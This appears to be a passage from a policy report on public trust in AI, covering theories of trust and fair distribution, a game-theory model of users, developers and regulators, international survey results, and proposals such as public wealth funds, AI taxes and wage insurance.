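People may accept a decision because they got a fair share or because they thought it was made fairly. A decision can be fair in one of these ways but not the other. For example, an employer might consult its staff for months about a new AI system and then keep all the savings, or announce the system without warning and pay everyone a bonus.

In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) provide some evidence that procedures affect trust. They followed employees for 14 months at an organisation that introduced a performance appraisal system its staff found more acceptable than the previous one. Trust in top management rose because employees came to see managers as having more ability, benevolence and integrity. Mayer and Davis studied an actual change, which is an advantage over a questionnaire about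 an imagined one. However, appraisals often influence pay and promotion, so some employees may have trusted their managers more because they expected to gain from the new system.

If public acceptance of AI depends on fair shares, a government can raise it by sending people money. If procedure matters independently, payments will achieve less than hoped unless workers also have a say. Collective bargaining, which Canada's public-sector unions want the government to strengthen, gives workers both a share of the gains and a say, so it would be hard to tell which of the two produced its effects.

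### A game between users, developers and regulators

The theories discussed so far explain why people trust, but not whether that trust makes developers behave better. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) study this question in *Trust AI Regulation?* using a mathematical game. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe or cut corners, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules or save the expense. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others in their own group who are doing better, so successful strategies spread even if nobody is fully rational.

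The payoffs below use the values that Alalawi and colleagues chose for simulations of cheap regulation. The number ε is the benefit users get from an unsafe system as a fraction of the benefit they get from a safe one. At ε = 0.5 they get half the benefit, and when ε is negative the unsafe system harms them.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
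|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Does not | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Does not | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| Stays away | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Safe | Does not | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

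A developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe is 1.5. A regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts AI. It spends 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 if it has to punish someone. In its version of the game, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) suggests that funding could depend on adoption this way if, for example, a tax on AI sales paid for regulation.

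Let x be the fraction of users who trust and z the fraction of regulators who enforce. A developer that cuts corners always saves the cost of safety, but it pays the penalty only when it meets both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator. This happens with probability xz. Safety is therefore the better strategy when

xz > cost of safety / penalty

With the values above, developers do better by being safe only if xz is greater than one third. If 60% of users trust and 60% of regulators enforce, xz is 0.36, which meets the condition. If only half the users trust and enforcement stays at 60%, xz falls to 0.30 and developers do better by cutting corners.

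Making trust as high as possible, as the condition seems to imply we should, is a problem because regulators receive their funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so enforcement only costs them money. Regulators who do nothing do better and others copy them, until none enforce the rules (z = 0). Even an enormous penalty then has no effect, since nobody imposes it.

Unconditional trust therefore fails in this game, because users who adopt AI whatever regulators do give regulators no reason to do their job. Developers then have no reason to make their systems safe. If an unsafe system is still somewhat useful (ε above zero), everyone ends up using unsafe AI. If an unsafe system is harmful, people eventually stop using AI at all.

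Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators who catch unsafe developers. This can produce an endless cycle, because once every developer is safe, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return. The second is conditional trust, in which users can see a regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is good. Regulators who don't enforce then lose their funding. When all developers are safe, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators if their funding, multiplied by the share of users willing to trust conditionally, is greater than the cost of enforcement. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, more than one user in eight must be willing. At a cost of 5, which Alalawi and colleagues use for sophisticated technology that is hard to test, enforcement is never worthwhile when all developers are safe, even if every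 user is willing. Conditional trust can then leave people worse off by keeping them from AI that is unsafe but still useful.

The game has no variable for how fairly the gains are divided, but it contains Coleman's rule. If y is the fraction of developers that are safe, a user does better by trusting when y + ε(1 − y) is above zero, where ε is the loss divided by the gain, with a negative sign. In the shop example, the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, so ε is −4 and the user should trust only if more than 80% of developers are safe. If she keeps a quarter of the gain and bears the same loss, ε becomes −16 and more than about 94% must be safe. In the game, a smaller share for users would therefore reduce adoption unless more developers became safe.

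In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), many of whom worked on the earlier model, let the same user and developer meet repeatedly. They define trust as checking less often. Some users, for example, check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row and then check only a quarter of the time. When checking cost little, developers in one simulation moved to full safety even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of being safe, because unsafe developers also lost customers. Over ten rounds against a user who always checks, a safe developer earned an average of 3.5 per round and an unsafe one 0.39, because the user left the unsafe developer after the first round. When checking cost more, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost more still, users stopped checking, developers exploited them and adoption collapsed.

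The repeated game also shows why a developer's large profits need not be a bad sign. Higher revenue makes safety more attractive to the developer, because an unsafe product would lose it more future business. In the one-off game, the developer's revenue of 4 does not affect the condition for safety, because a trusting user pays it whether or not the product is safe.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. A regulator with a fixed budget would not lose money when users left, so conditional trust would put less pressure on it. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that users in their model cannot choose between competing AI systems and that the model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. The model is more useful for showing that unconditional trust can remove the incentive for safety than for predicting how much conditional trust a real country needs.

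### What would count against each theory

People who think AI is unsafe may also think that its gains go to a few people. Each of these theories could explain this pattern, but so could a general attitude towards AI. Slovic's later essay *The Psychology of Risk* (2010) discusses the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by whether its source feels good or bad. Someone who dislikes AI might call it both dangerous and unfair even if neither belief caused the other.

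| View | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is a bet (Coleman) | People who expect a larger share will rely on AI with less assurance of safety | The promised share makes no difference, even to people who are nearly willing to rely on AI |
| Unequal gains reveal motives (Mayer and colleagues) | People believe a safety claim less when the company keeps most of the gains | People find the claim equally credible however the company divides the gains |
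| Trust is easier to lose than to win (Slovic) | Bad news lowers trust more than comparable good news raises it | Good and bad news of similar importance change trust equally |
| Fair procedure matters independently | Having a say raises acceptance even when shares stay the same | Having a say has no effect once shares are fixed |
| Conditional trust disciplines developers (Alalawi and colleagues) | Users respond to a regulator's record, and developers become safer where regulators enforce | Users ignore the record, or developers are just as safe without enforcement |
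| A general attitude drives both beliefs | Any news that makes people like AI more improves both judgements | News about shares changes views of fairness but not of safety |
| Safety and distribution are separate concerns | News about shares changes views of fairness but not of safety or willingness to use AI | News about shares changes belief in safety claims or willingness to use AI |

A survey experiment could distinguish several of these views. Researchers would give everyone the same safety report on a product, randomly vary who receives the gains, and ask how safe the product is and whether people would use it. If a larger share of the gains made people more willing to use the product but did not change their safety ratings, that would favour Coleman's view. A change in the safety ratings would suggest that people were inferring motives, but it could also come from a better mood. To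 test for that, the researchers would need another group that read good news about the company unrelated to money or honesty. If neither answer changed, the separate-concerns view would look much stronger.

A fair test needs a product that could do serious harm and that many people are undecided about, such as software that helps a doctor choose a treatment. Suppose instead that the product is an AI system for recommending films, and that a user stands to lose 1 if it fails and gain 10 if it works. By Coleman's rule, she would use it if she thought it had more than a 9% chance of working, or more than 29% if she kept only a quarter of the gain. Almost everyone would already be more confident than that, so the promised share would hardly affect their decisions even if Coleman were right.

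## Surveys of trust in AI, its makers and its regulators

In autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was bad for society, but they were evenly divided on whether it was bad for them personally. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Strong feelings were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good. The pollsters interviewed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, and the margin of error was two points.

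The two answers add up to 99%, so respondents apparently had no middle option. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University offered one. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said it does more harm, and 9% said it does more good. Many people evidently have a mixed view, which ABC's respondents apparently could not express. A politician could truthfully cite ABC's poll to say that most Americans think AI is bad, or Gallup's to say that six in ten think it does at least as much good as harm.

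Gallup has repeated its questions since 2023, so its survey is more useful for tracking trends. The share of respondents who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to the 40% of 2023. Over the same year, the share who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, though it was even lower in 2023 and 2024. Opinion changed most among adults under 30. The share of them who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and only 20% now trust businesses with AI, down from 30% a year earlier.

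Over the same three years, Americans became slightly more impressed by what AI can do. The share who think it drives a car worse than a person fell by seven points, and the shares who think it gives worse financial and medical advice fell by six and five points. Yet about as many people saw more harm than good in AI in 2026 as in 2023. This fits Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory, which treats competence and good intentions as separate grounds for trust.

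Many Americans worry about AI, but few name it as a policy priority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted on 24–28 September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But respondents could call every goal important. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December 2025 but far below the shares that named jobs and the cost of living.

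### Whether the same people fear hacking, job losses and inequality

The ABC poll asked people to rate the risk that the growth of AI will lead to several bad outcomes. The table gives the percentage who answered "high risk". ABC reports only that majorities of each party gave that answer for hacking and jobs.

| Outcome | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | Majority | Majority | Majority |
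| The loss of many jobs | 65 | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| More economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

These totals limit how much the fears can overlap. If 73% see a high risk of hacking and 65% a high risk to jobs, between 38% and 65% must see both. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 47% would hold both. The published results do not include the actual overlap, so they do not show whether people who think AI is insecure are especially likely to expect economic harm. They do show that at least 40% of Americans see a high risk of hacking but not of extinction. A government that reassured people about one of these risks would still leave many worried about the other.

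The party figures give some support to the idea that a general attitude to AI drives specific fears. Democrats are the most worried and Republicans the least about all three outcomes with published figures. However, the gap between the parties is 13 points on losing the ability to decide, 16 on extinction and 30 on inequality. Something besides a general dislike of AI must widen the gap on inequality, most likely the parties' earlier disagreement about inequality itself.

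More than half of Republicans see a high risk to jobs, but only 36% see a high risk of more inequality, so at least 14% of Republicans see a high risk to jobs but not of more inequality. A promise to protect jobs could therefore appeal to both parties, while a promise to share wealth more equally would mostly address a worry among Democrats and independents.

Among people under 30, 65% say AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But majorities of every age group see high risks of hacking and job losses. Income seems to matter little, since similar majorities of richer and poorer Americans see a high risk of more inequality.

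### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

The largest international survey is the KPMG and University of Melbourne study that ranked Canada 42nd. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked "How willing are you to trust AI", defining trust as willingness to rely on a system's output or share information with it. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither.

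People trusted AI more in health care (52%) than in human resources (42%). More people agreed that AI systems give accurate and helpful output (65%) than agreed that the systems are safe, secure and ethical (52%). In Finland, where trust was lowest, half thought AI helpful and a third thought it safe to use.

Trust was much higher in emerging economies. It was highest in Nigeria, at 79%, and above 60% in India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In Japan and Finland it was 28% or less.

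| Percentage of respondents who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 39 | 57 |
| Expect benefits from AI | 79 | 90 |
| Have experienced or observed benefits | 65 | 82 |
| Are concerned about negative outcomes | 79 | 78 |
| Have experienced or observed negative outcomes | 40 | 46 |
| Have some AI training or education | 32 | 50 |
| Use AI regularly | 58 | 80 |

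People in emerging economies are as likely as people in rich countries to be concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and slightly more of them report having seen it do harm, but fewer say they feel worried about it (56% against 64%). Job loss is the top concern, or tied for first, in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The two groups differ more clearly on benefits. People in emerging economies expect more of them and say they have received more. These answers fit Coleman's rule that a larger gain justifies trust at the same risk.

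Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) offer a similar explanation in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. AI can fill gaps in services, for example where there are few doctors, so it improves more on what people had before. They also suggest that people in these countries see AI as a way to speed up economic progress. People there are also more confident in companies and more likely to think existing rules are adequate.

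Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. An online survey reaches a more privileged part of the population in a poorer country than it does in Finland. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, notes that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap remained after they controlled for age and education. Income and city life could still explain part of it, and high earners in the survey were twice as likely to trust AI as low earners. Stanford HAI also reports that AI use across whole populations rises with national income per head, whereas in this survey employees in emerging economies use AI more than those in advanced economies.

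Respondents in emerging economies did not report more concern about risks, as they should have if they were simply readier to give positive or strong answers. This makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since politeness might make people praise a technology but not complain about it.

### What predicts trust in the 47-country study

Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of trust with four groups of predictors: knowledge of AI, expected benefits, concern about risks, and what they call the institutional pathway. The last combines a belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that governments, technology companies, universities and others will develop and use AI in the public's interest.

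Institutions were by far the strongest predictor of trust, with a coefficient of 0.62. A coefficient measures how much trust changes with one predictor when the others stay the same. Expected benefits came second, while concern about risks had a coefficient of only −0.08. Together the predictors accounted for 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

Taken at face value, the model suggests that governments could raise trust through credible regulation and that calming people's fears would achieve little. But the high figure may partly reflect overlap between the questions, because people who say that companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest have nearly said that they trust AI. The answers also come from one questionnaire at one time, so trust may shape views of regulation rather than the reverse. People who like AI may assume that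 the rules are good enough without knowing what they are, and most respondents were unaware of any laws or policies that applied to AI.

### Trust in governments and companies

Estimates of the share of Americans who trust their government to regulate AI range from 31% to 44%. Stanford HAI reports two of the three polls in the table below. The third is Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned.

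| What Americans judged | When | Share who trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether their government will regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | March–April 2025 | 31% |
| Whether the United States can regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | Spring 2025 | 44% |
| Whether the Trump administration will regulate AI in a way that protects the public (Tech Oversight) | December 2025 | 36% |

Ipsos and Pew ran their surveys at about the same time, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between their results. The gap may exist because people can think their government capable of regulating AI but doubt that it will act responsibly. The wording of the third question brings in opinions of the president, and respondents had just answered a question about who benefits most from his AI policies.

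The Ipsos survey asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries the same question, which makes comparisons between countries more reliable. Trust in regulators averaged 54%. It was 81% in Singapore, 40% in Canada, 39% in Britain and 33% in Hungary, and lowest in the United States. Trust does not simply fall as countries get richer, since Singapore is rich and Hungary counts as an emerging economy in the Melbourne study.

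American political parties are unlikely to help much in raising these figures. ABC News found that 49% of respondents trust neither party to handle AI, while Labow reports 39% for a similar question two weeks earlier. The two polls probably offered different answer options, since the answers Labow lists add up to 83% and ABC's add up to 94%.

Americans trust large technology companies less than they trust the government. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October, 71% did not trust big technology companies "at all" to act in society's best interest when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Data centres are more unpopular than AI, so these answers may overstate general distrust of the companies. Even so, 76% said the government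 was doing too little to regulate AI itself, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day.

Most Britons also want AI to be regulated, but worry that the government will favour the industry. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports polling of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director. Just over half did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the sector's needs before the public's. This helps to explain why 89% called it important that AI be regulated independently.

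That 89% is weaker evidence for a new regulator than it looks, because few people would say that regulation should depend on the companies it covers. When Gillespie and colleagues asked who should regulate AI, people in most countries preferred national governments, or governments working with industry, to an independent AI regulator. People like the word "independent", but they may be less keen on a separate body when the alternative is a government they can vote out. Support for independent testing is clearer. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of Americans want independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% want the government to do it and 37% the company concerned.

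In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both mild regulation, such as slowing AI development, and strong regulation, such as banning some systems. Those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions, while those who saw greater risks wanted more regulation.

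A government that tries to "build trust in AI" may therefore undermine its own safety laws if it mainly raises trust in the companies. Combining trust in companies and trust in government into one score could hide this pattern, because the two could cancel out. However, the study shows only correlations, and a different president was in office in 2023. People who favor regulation in general may have trusted that government for that reason, and they may not trust the present one.

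### Whether people would trust AI more after a slowdown or new rules

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026. In it, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Among people who use AI every day, 78% supported a pause or slowdown and 72% said a slowdown would increase their trust.

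In Just Capital's survey, the heaviest users were the keenest on a slowdown. This is surprising and may not hold more widely, because the sample was not drawn at random from the population. In the University of Southern California's nationally representative survey, daily users were slightly less likely than other people to want more regulation. The heaviest users in Just Capital's survey were also more likely to think that increased competition from Chinese models would be a major problem in a pause (46%, compared with 33% of all respondents).

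Those who supported a pause most often wanted it to deal with privacy and security (21%) or with safety and loss of control (20%). Although Americans fear for jobs, only 10% of these supporters named job losses first.

Four in five people in the 47-country study also said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had other safeguards, such as human oversight, monitoring or independent checks. Parker reports that 72% of people surveyed in Britain in 2024 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from the previous survey.

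These answers are predictions people make about themselves, and they lose nothing by making them. Someone who favours a slowdown has an obvious reason to say it would raise her trust, because that answer supports the policy. Respondents also learn from the question that the safeguard exists. In real life they would have to hear about it, and most people have not heard of the rules already in place. Gillespie and colleagues found that the perceived adequacy of regulation did not change overall between 2022 and 2024, while governments were drafting AI policies.

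### Whether people must trust AI before they use it

Canada's strategy assumes that people must trust AI before they will use it. People who trust AI do use it more. In the 47-country study, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Vigers and Lall report that 46% of AI users trust it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all Americans.

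However, trust in AI and use of it have moved in opposite directions. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and again in 2024.

| Percentage | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52 | 43 |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63 | 56 |
| Worried about AI | 49 | 62 |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54 | 67 |
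| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34 | 71 |

The correlation between trusting AI and using it is compatible with use growing while trust falls. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 100 employees trust AI. Of those 50, 35 use it, and so do 20 of the other 50, for a total of 55 users. Two years later only 40 employees trust AI, but 34 of them use it, as do 36 of the other 60, for a total of 70 users. In both years, employees who trust AI are more likely to use it. Better tools or pressure from managers could increase use even as trust falls.

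The researchers think trust fell because people who used AI more learned about its limits. If so, trust may now be better calibrated. But "AI" also meant something different by 2024. A respondent who thought of a satnav in 2022 may have thought of ChatGPT two years later, and she could rate ChatGPT lower without having changed her opinion of satnavs.

Employees who do not use AI rarely give distrust as the reason. In the 47-country study, 27% of employees never used it intentionally at work. Of these, 58% said it was not helpful, required or used for their work, and 19% preferred to work without it. Only 12% said they did not trust it, which is about 3% of all employees. Distrust was more common as a reason in some rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Sweden, where 15–20% of non-users cited it. Some people who call AI unhelpful may mean that they expect it to make mistakes,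 so these figures could understate the effect of distrust, but they are consistent with what Canadian firms told Statistics Canada.

People's refusals to use AI don't follow the stakes very closely either. In April, YouGov asked 1,082 Americans which tasks they had used AI for or would consider using it for (*AI Usage*, 2026). It found that 42% would not consider asking AI for health advice, but 52% would not consider using it to write an email to someone, even though a bad email is usually less dangerous than bad medical advice. Many who refuse probably want to write to their friends themselves, and better safety testing would not change that.

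People can also rely on AI more than they say they trust it. About half of the employees in the 47-country study said they trusted AI at work, but two thirds admitted relying on its output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes because of AI. If trust means checking less often, as in Bashir and colleagues' model, many employees trust AI more than they say in surveys, and some trust it too much.

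Distrust seems to be a bigger obstacle for organisations that are held responsible for the results. Parker cites research in which a large majority of British family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She adds that many police forces have hesitated to adopt newer biometric technology, such as face recognition, without clearer rules. A doctor who relies on a faulty system may harm a patient and face a complaint, whereas an office worker can usually correct a bad draft. Parker's institute campaigns for regulation, but her examples fit the theory that people need more assurance when they have more to lose.

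Trust in an employer may also affect what people get out of AI, even if it has little effect on whether they use it. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 US employees in a Gallup panel from 2023 to early 2026. The share using AI frequently rose from under 10% to over 27%. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than similar employees who did not. Trust in leaders was associated with a difference of only 1.6 points.

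Makridis compared the same people over time and found that frequent AI users in high-trust workplaces reported much larger productivity gains, by 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations. They also used AI more for learning and generating ideas, and less for automating routine work. Makridis attributes this to employees experimenting more when they think an early mistake won't damage their careers. But the employees estimated their own gains, and those who have come to trust their managers may also rate the tools those managers provide more favorably. If the effect is real, a country could meet a target for AI adoption while workers who distrust their employers gain little from it.

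## Surveys of who is expected to gain and which remedies people support

Few American workers expect workers to get most of the benefit from AI at work. In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Only 6% thought most or all of the benefit would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit. Ipsos interviewed 1,533 adults in the workforce in June for Groundwork, a progressive think tank with an interest in the result. Workers might say much the same of any new equipment their employer buys, so these answers may reflect their opinion of employers as much as of AI.

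Two thirds of these workers expected AI to make work in general worse, by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, and this share hardly varied with income or education. Expectations for their own jobs varied a lot. Among those with a college degree, 46% expected AI to improve their own job, compared with only 19% of those with a high school education. One in ten workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. Among Black workers, 12% expected this, compared with 4% of white workers.

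Half of workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no degree never use AI at work, while 80% of graduates use it at least occasionally. Graduates may be more hopeful because they have tried the tools, or because their jobs are easier to improve with a chatbot. Either way, lower-paid workers expect a smaller gain and a larger loss, so by Coleman's rule they should want more proof of safety than graduates do.

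In most other countries, too, more people expect AI to reduce jobs than to create them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). In the median country, 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 9% expected more jobs, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job growth than job losses, by 27% to 26%.

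Pew found that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, mainly because poorer people were more often unsure. This is compatible with Groundwork's seemingly opposite finding, because Pew asked about jobs in the whole country, while Groundwork's breakdowns are about people's own jobs. A well-paid engineer, for example, can expect AI to destroy many jobs but not her own.

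In all 37 countries surveyed, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news site APN (АПН), lists the highest shares expecting a wider gap: 54% in South Korea, 52% in Australia and 46% in the United States. Pakistan had the largest share expecting a narrower gap, at 24%, and in most countries that share was no more than 10%. Since 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs and only 46% expect a wider gap, at least a quarter must expect fewer jobs without expecting a wider gap, as some Republicans did in the ABC News poll.

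### How the public, investors and executives would use the gains

The American public and company executives disagree about where the profits from AI should go. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* reports that in summer 2026, 63% of the public and 67% of investors and analysts wanted companies to reinvest these profits in workers. Executives preferred to spend them on research and development (72%) or return them to shareholders (54%). Just Capital, which designed the survey, is a nonprofit that encourages companies to treat workers and communities well.

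These percentages show how many respondents chose each option, not how much money they would give to it. An executive who picks research may also want to raise pay, and "reinvesting in workers" could mean higher wages or a training course. The first wave of the survey is more informative because it asked how companies should divide the gains. In Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), executives assigned 30% to research and development, 28% to shareholders and 15% to training workers. Executives seem more willing to offer workers training than anything else, and about three quarters planned to provide it, but they assigned it only about half as much as research or shareholders.

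Investors' generosity is surprising, because money spent on workers does not go to shareholders, at least at first. The first wave's investor sample may explain it. Just Capital recruited 98 people from those registered for a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, and only 56 of them were institutional investors. The Harris Poll's online survey of 2,052 members of the public had a much better sample.

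The executive sample was also small, with 111 respondents. Between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, the share of executives willing to spend more than 5% of their AI investment on displaced workers rose from 9% to 17%. If the later sample was about as small as the first, the rise could easily be due to chance.

All three groups were more concerned about AI safety and security than about falling behind foreign competitors. It was a top concern for 62% of investors, 53% of the public and 46% of executives. Of every $100 million a company invests in AI, the public and investors wanted more than $5 million to go on safety, while executives planned to spend $1 million to $5 million. The public also wanted more than $10 million to go to workers displaced by AI. Just Capital's spending bands are too broad for an exact comparison, but the public clearly did not think safety should come at the expense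 of economic protection.

Executives and investors worried most about disinformation and malicious use, and much less about losing control of AI. Given a list of five risks, an average of about 43% of the public put each of four among their top two. Just Capital takes this to mean that people see all the risks as about equally important. But if everyone had picked two at random, each risk would have got 40%. People may worry about all the risks, different people may worry about different ones, or many may have no firm view of which is worst.

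### A public stake in AI companies

A public wealth fund would make citizens part-owners of the companies that sell AI. The state could buy the shares or make companies hand them over. Suppose a company with 100 million shares had to issue another 100 million to the fund. The fund would then own half the company, and an investor who used to own 10% would own 5%. A government that holds shares earns money from dividends and from selling shares that have risen in value, according to a Fortune (2026) article on a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders.

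Giving the public a stake in AI companies has supporters beyond the left. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support government ownership of stock in AI companies. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in the industry, according to CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. But government ownership alone does not distribute the gains to the public. Income from the US government's current shareholdings goes back to the government and is not earmarked for a specific use, and the Fortune article's author knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

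The payments could also be small for years. A half stake in a $1 trillion company that paid a 1% annual dividend would bring in $5 billion a year, or about $15 for each American. The fund could pay out more by selling shares, but it would then benefit less from any later growth. But the payments would be largest if AI companies became enormously profitable, which may also be when workers most needed the money.

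The main economic objection is that investors who expect to lose half of their return will put less money into AI, or put it into companies abroad. One reply is that the state could buy the shares at market price. This takes nothing from investors, but the public then gains only if the companies do better than the market expected. Another reply is that if AI companies earn far more than investors needed in order to invest, the state can take some of the excess without discouraging them. Whether returns are that high is easier to judge in hindsight than when companies are raising the money.

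Ownership also gives the state a reason to be lenient on safety, because the fund's shares may fall if a regulator delays a new model. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, regulators whose funding depended on AI adoption had a similar conflict, and they stopped enforcing unless users watched them. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, replies that a well-designed fund can avoid this conflict. For example, its managers could be independent of both ministers and the regulator. This would protect the regulator from direct pressure, though the finance ministry would still know what a strict decision might cost. Ma would also have the fund reinvest in national capabilities as well as pay dividends to citizens. This might make the country richer, but the dividends would be smaller and less noticeable.

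### Taxes on AI and payments to everyone

A tax raises money without making the state an owner. Governments could tax the profits of AI companies, the data centres they run, or the use of AI by other businesses. A "robot tax" would charge employers who replace workers with machines.

Economists usually object to taxing automation because it discourages companies from becoming more productive. Automation is also hard to define. A bookkeeper's new spreadsheet does work that a clerk once did, and few people would want to tax it. A tax on AI use might hurt small firms, since software vendors could pass it on in higher fees. Supporters can reply that American employers already pay payroll tax on wages and none on software, so the current tax system favours replacing people. Taxing unusually high profits instead of use would avoid most of these problems, but it would raise little from an AI company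 that is growing fast but making losses.

The revenue could pay for a dividend to every citizen. Semafor reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress, calls direct payments a necessary "insurance policy" against the disruption AI could cause. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Tesla have endorsed similar ideas. Critics point to the cost and to experiments with basic income that did not work as intended. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $3.1 trillion a year. As Bores's comparison with insurance suggests, payments could start only if AI displaced many workers, and the program would cost little otherwise. But the government would have to decide what counted as displacement by AI, and a worker laid off in a small early wave might get nothing.

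### Help for workers who lose their jobs

Wage insurance is for people who find new work at lower pay, so it does not help those who cannot find a job. Suppose a claims adjuster who earned $60,000 loses her job to AI and finds another at $40,000. Insurance covering half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year, perhaps for two years. Critics object that it subsidises worse jobs and may tempt people to stop looking for better ones. Defenders reply that she receives nothing until she is back at work, so unlike unemployment benefit it gives her a reason to return quickly.

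Retraining is meant to restore workers' earning power rather than compensate them for losing it. It is hard to know what to teach, because AI may become able to do the new job before the worker finishes the course. Earlier government programmes have also often had disappointing results. Supporters can answer that training works better when employers with vacancies help design it, but this is possible only where there are vacancies.

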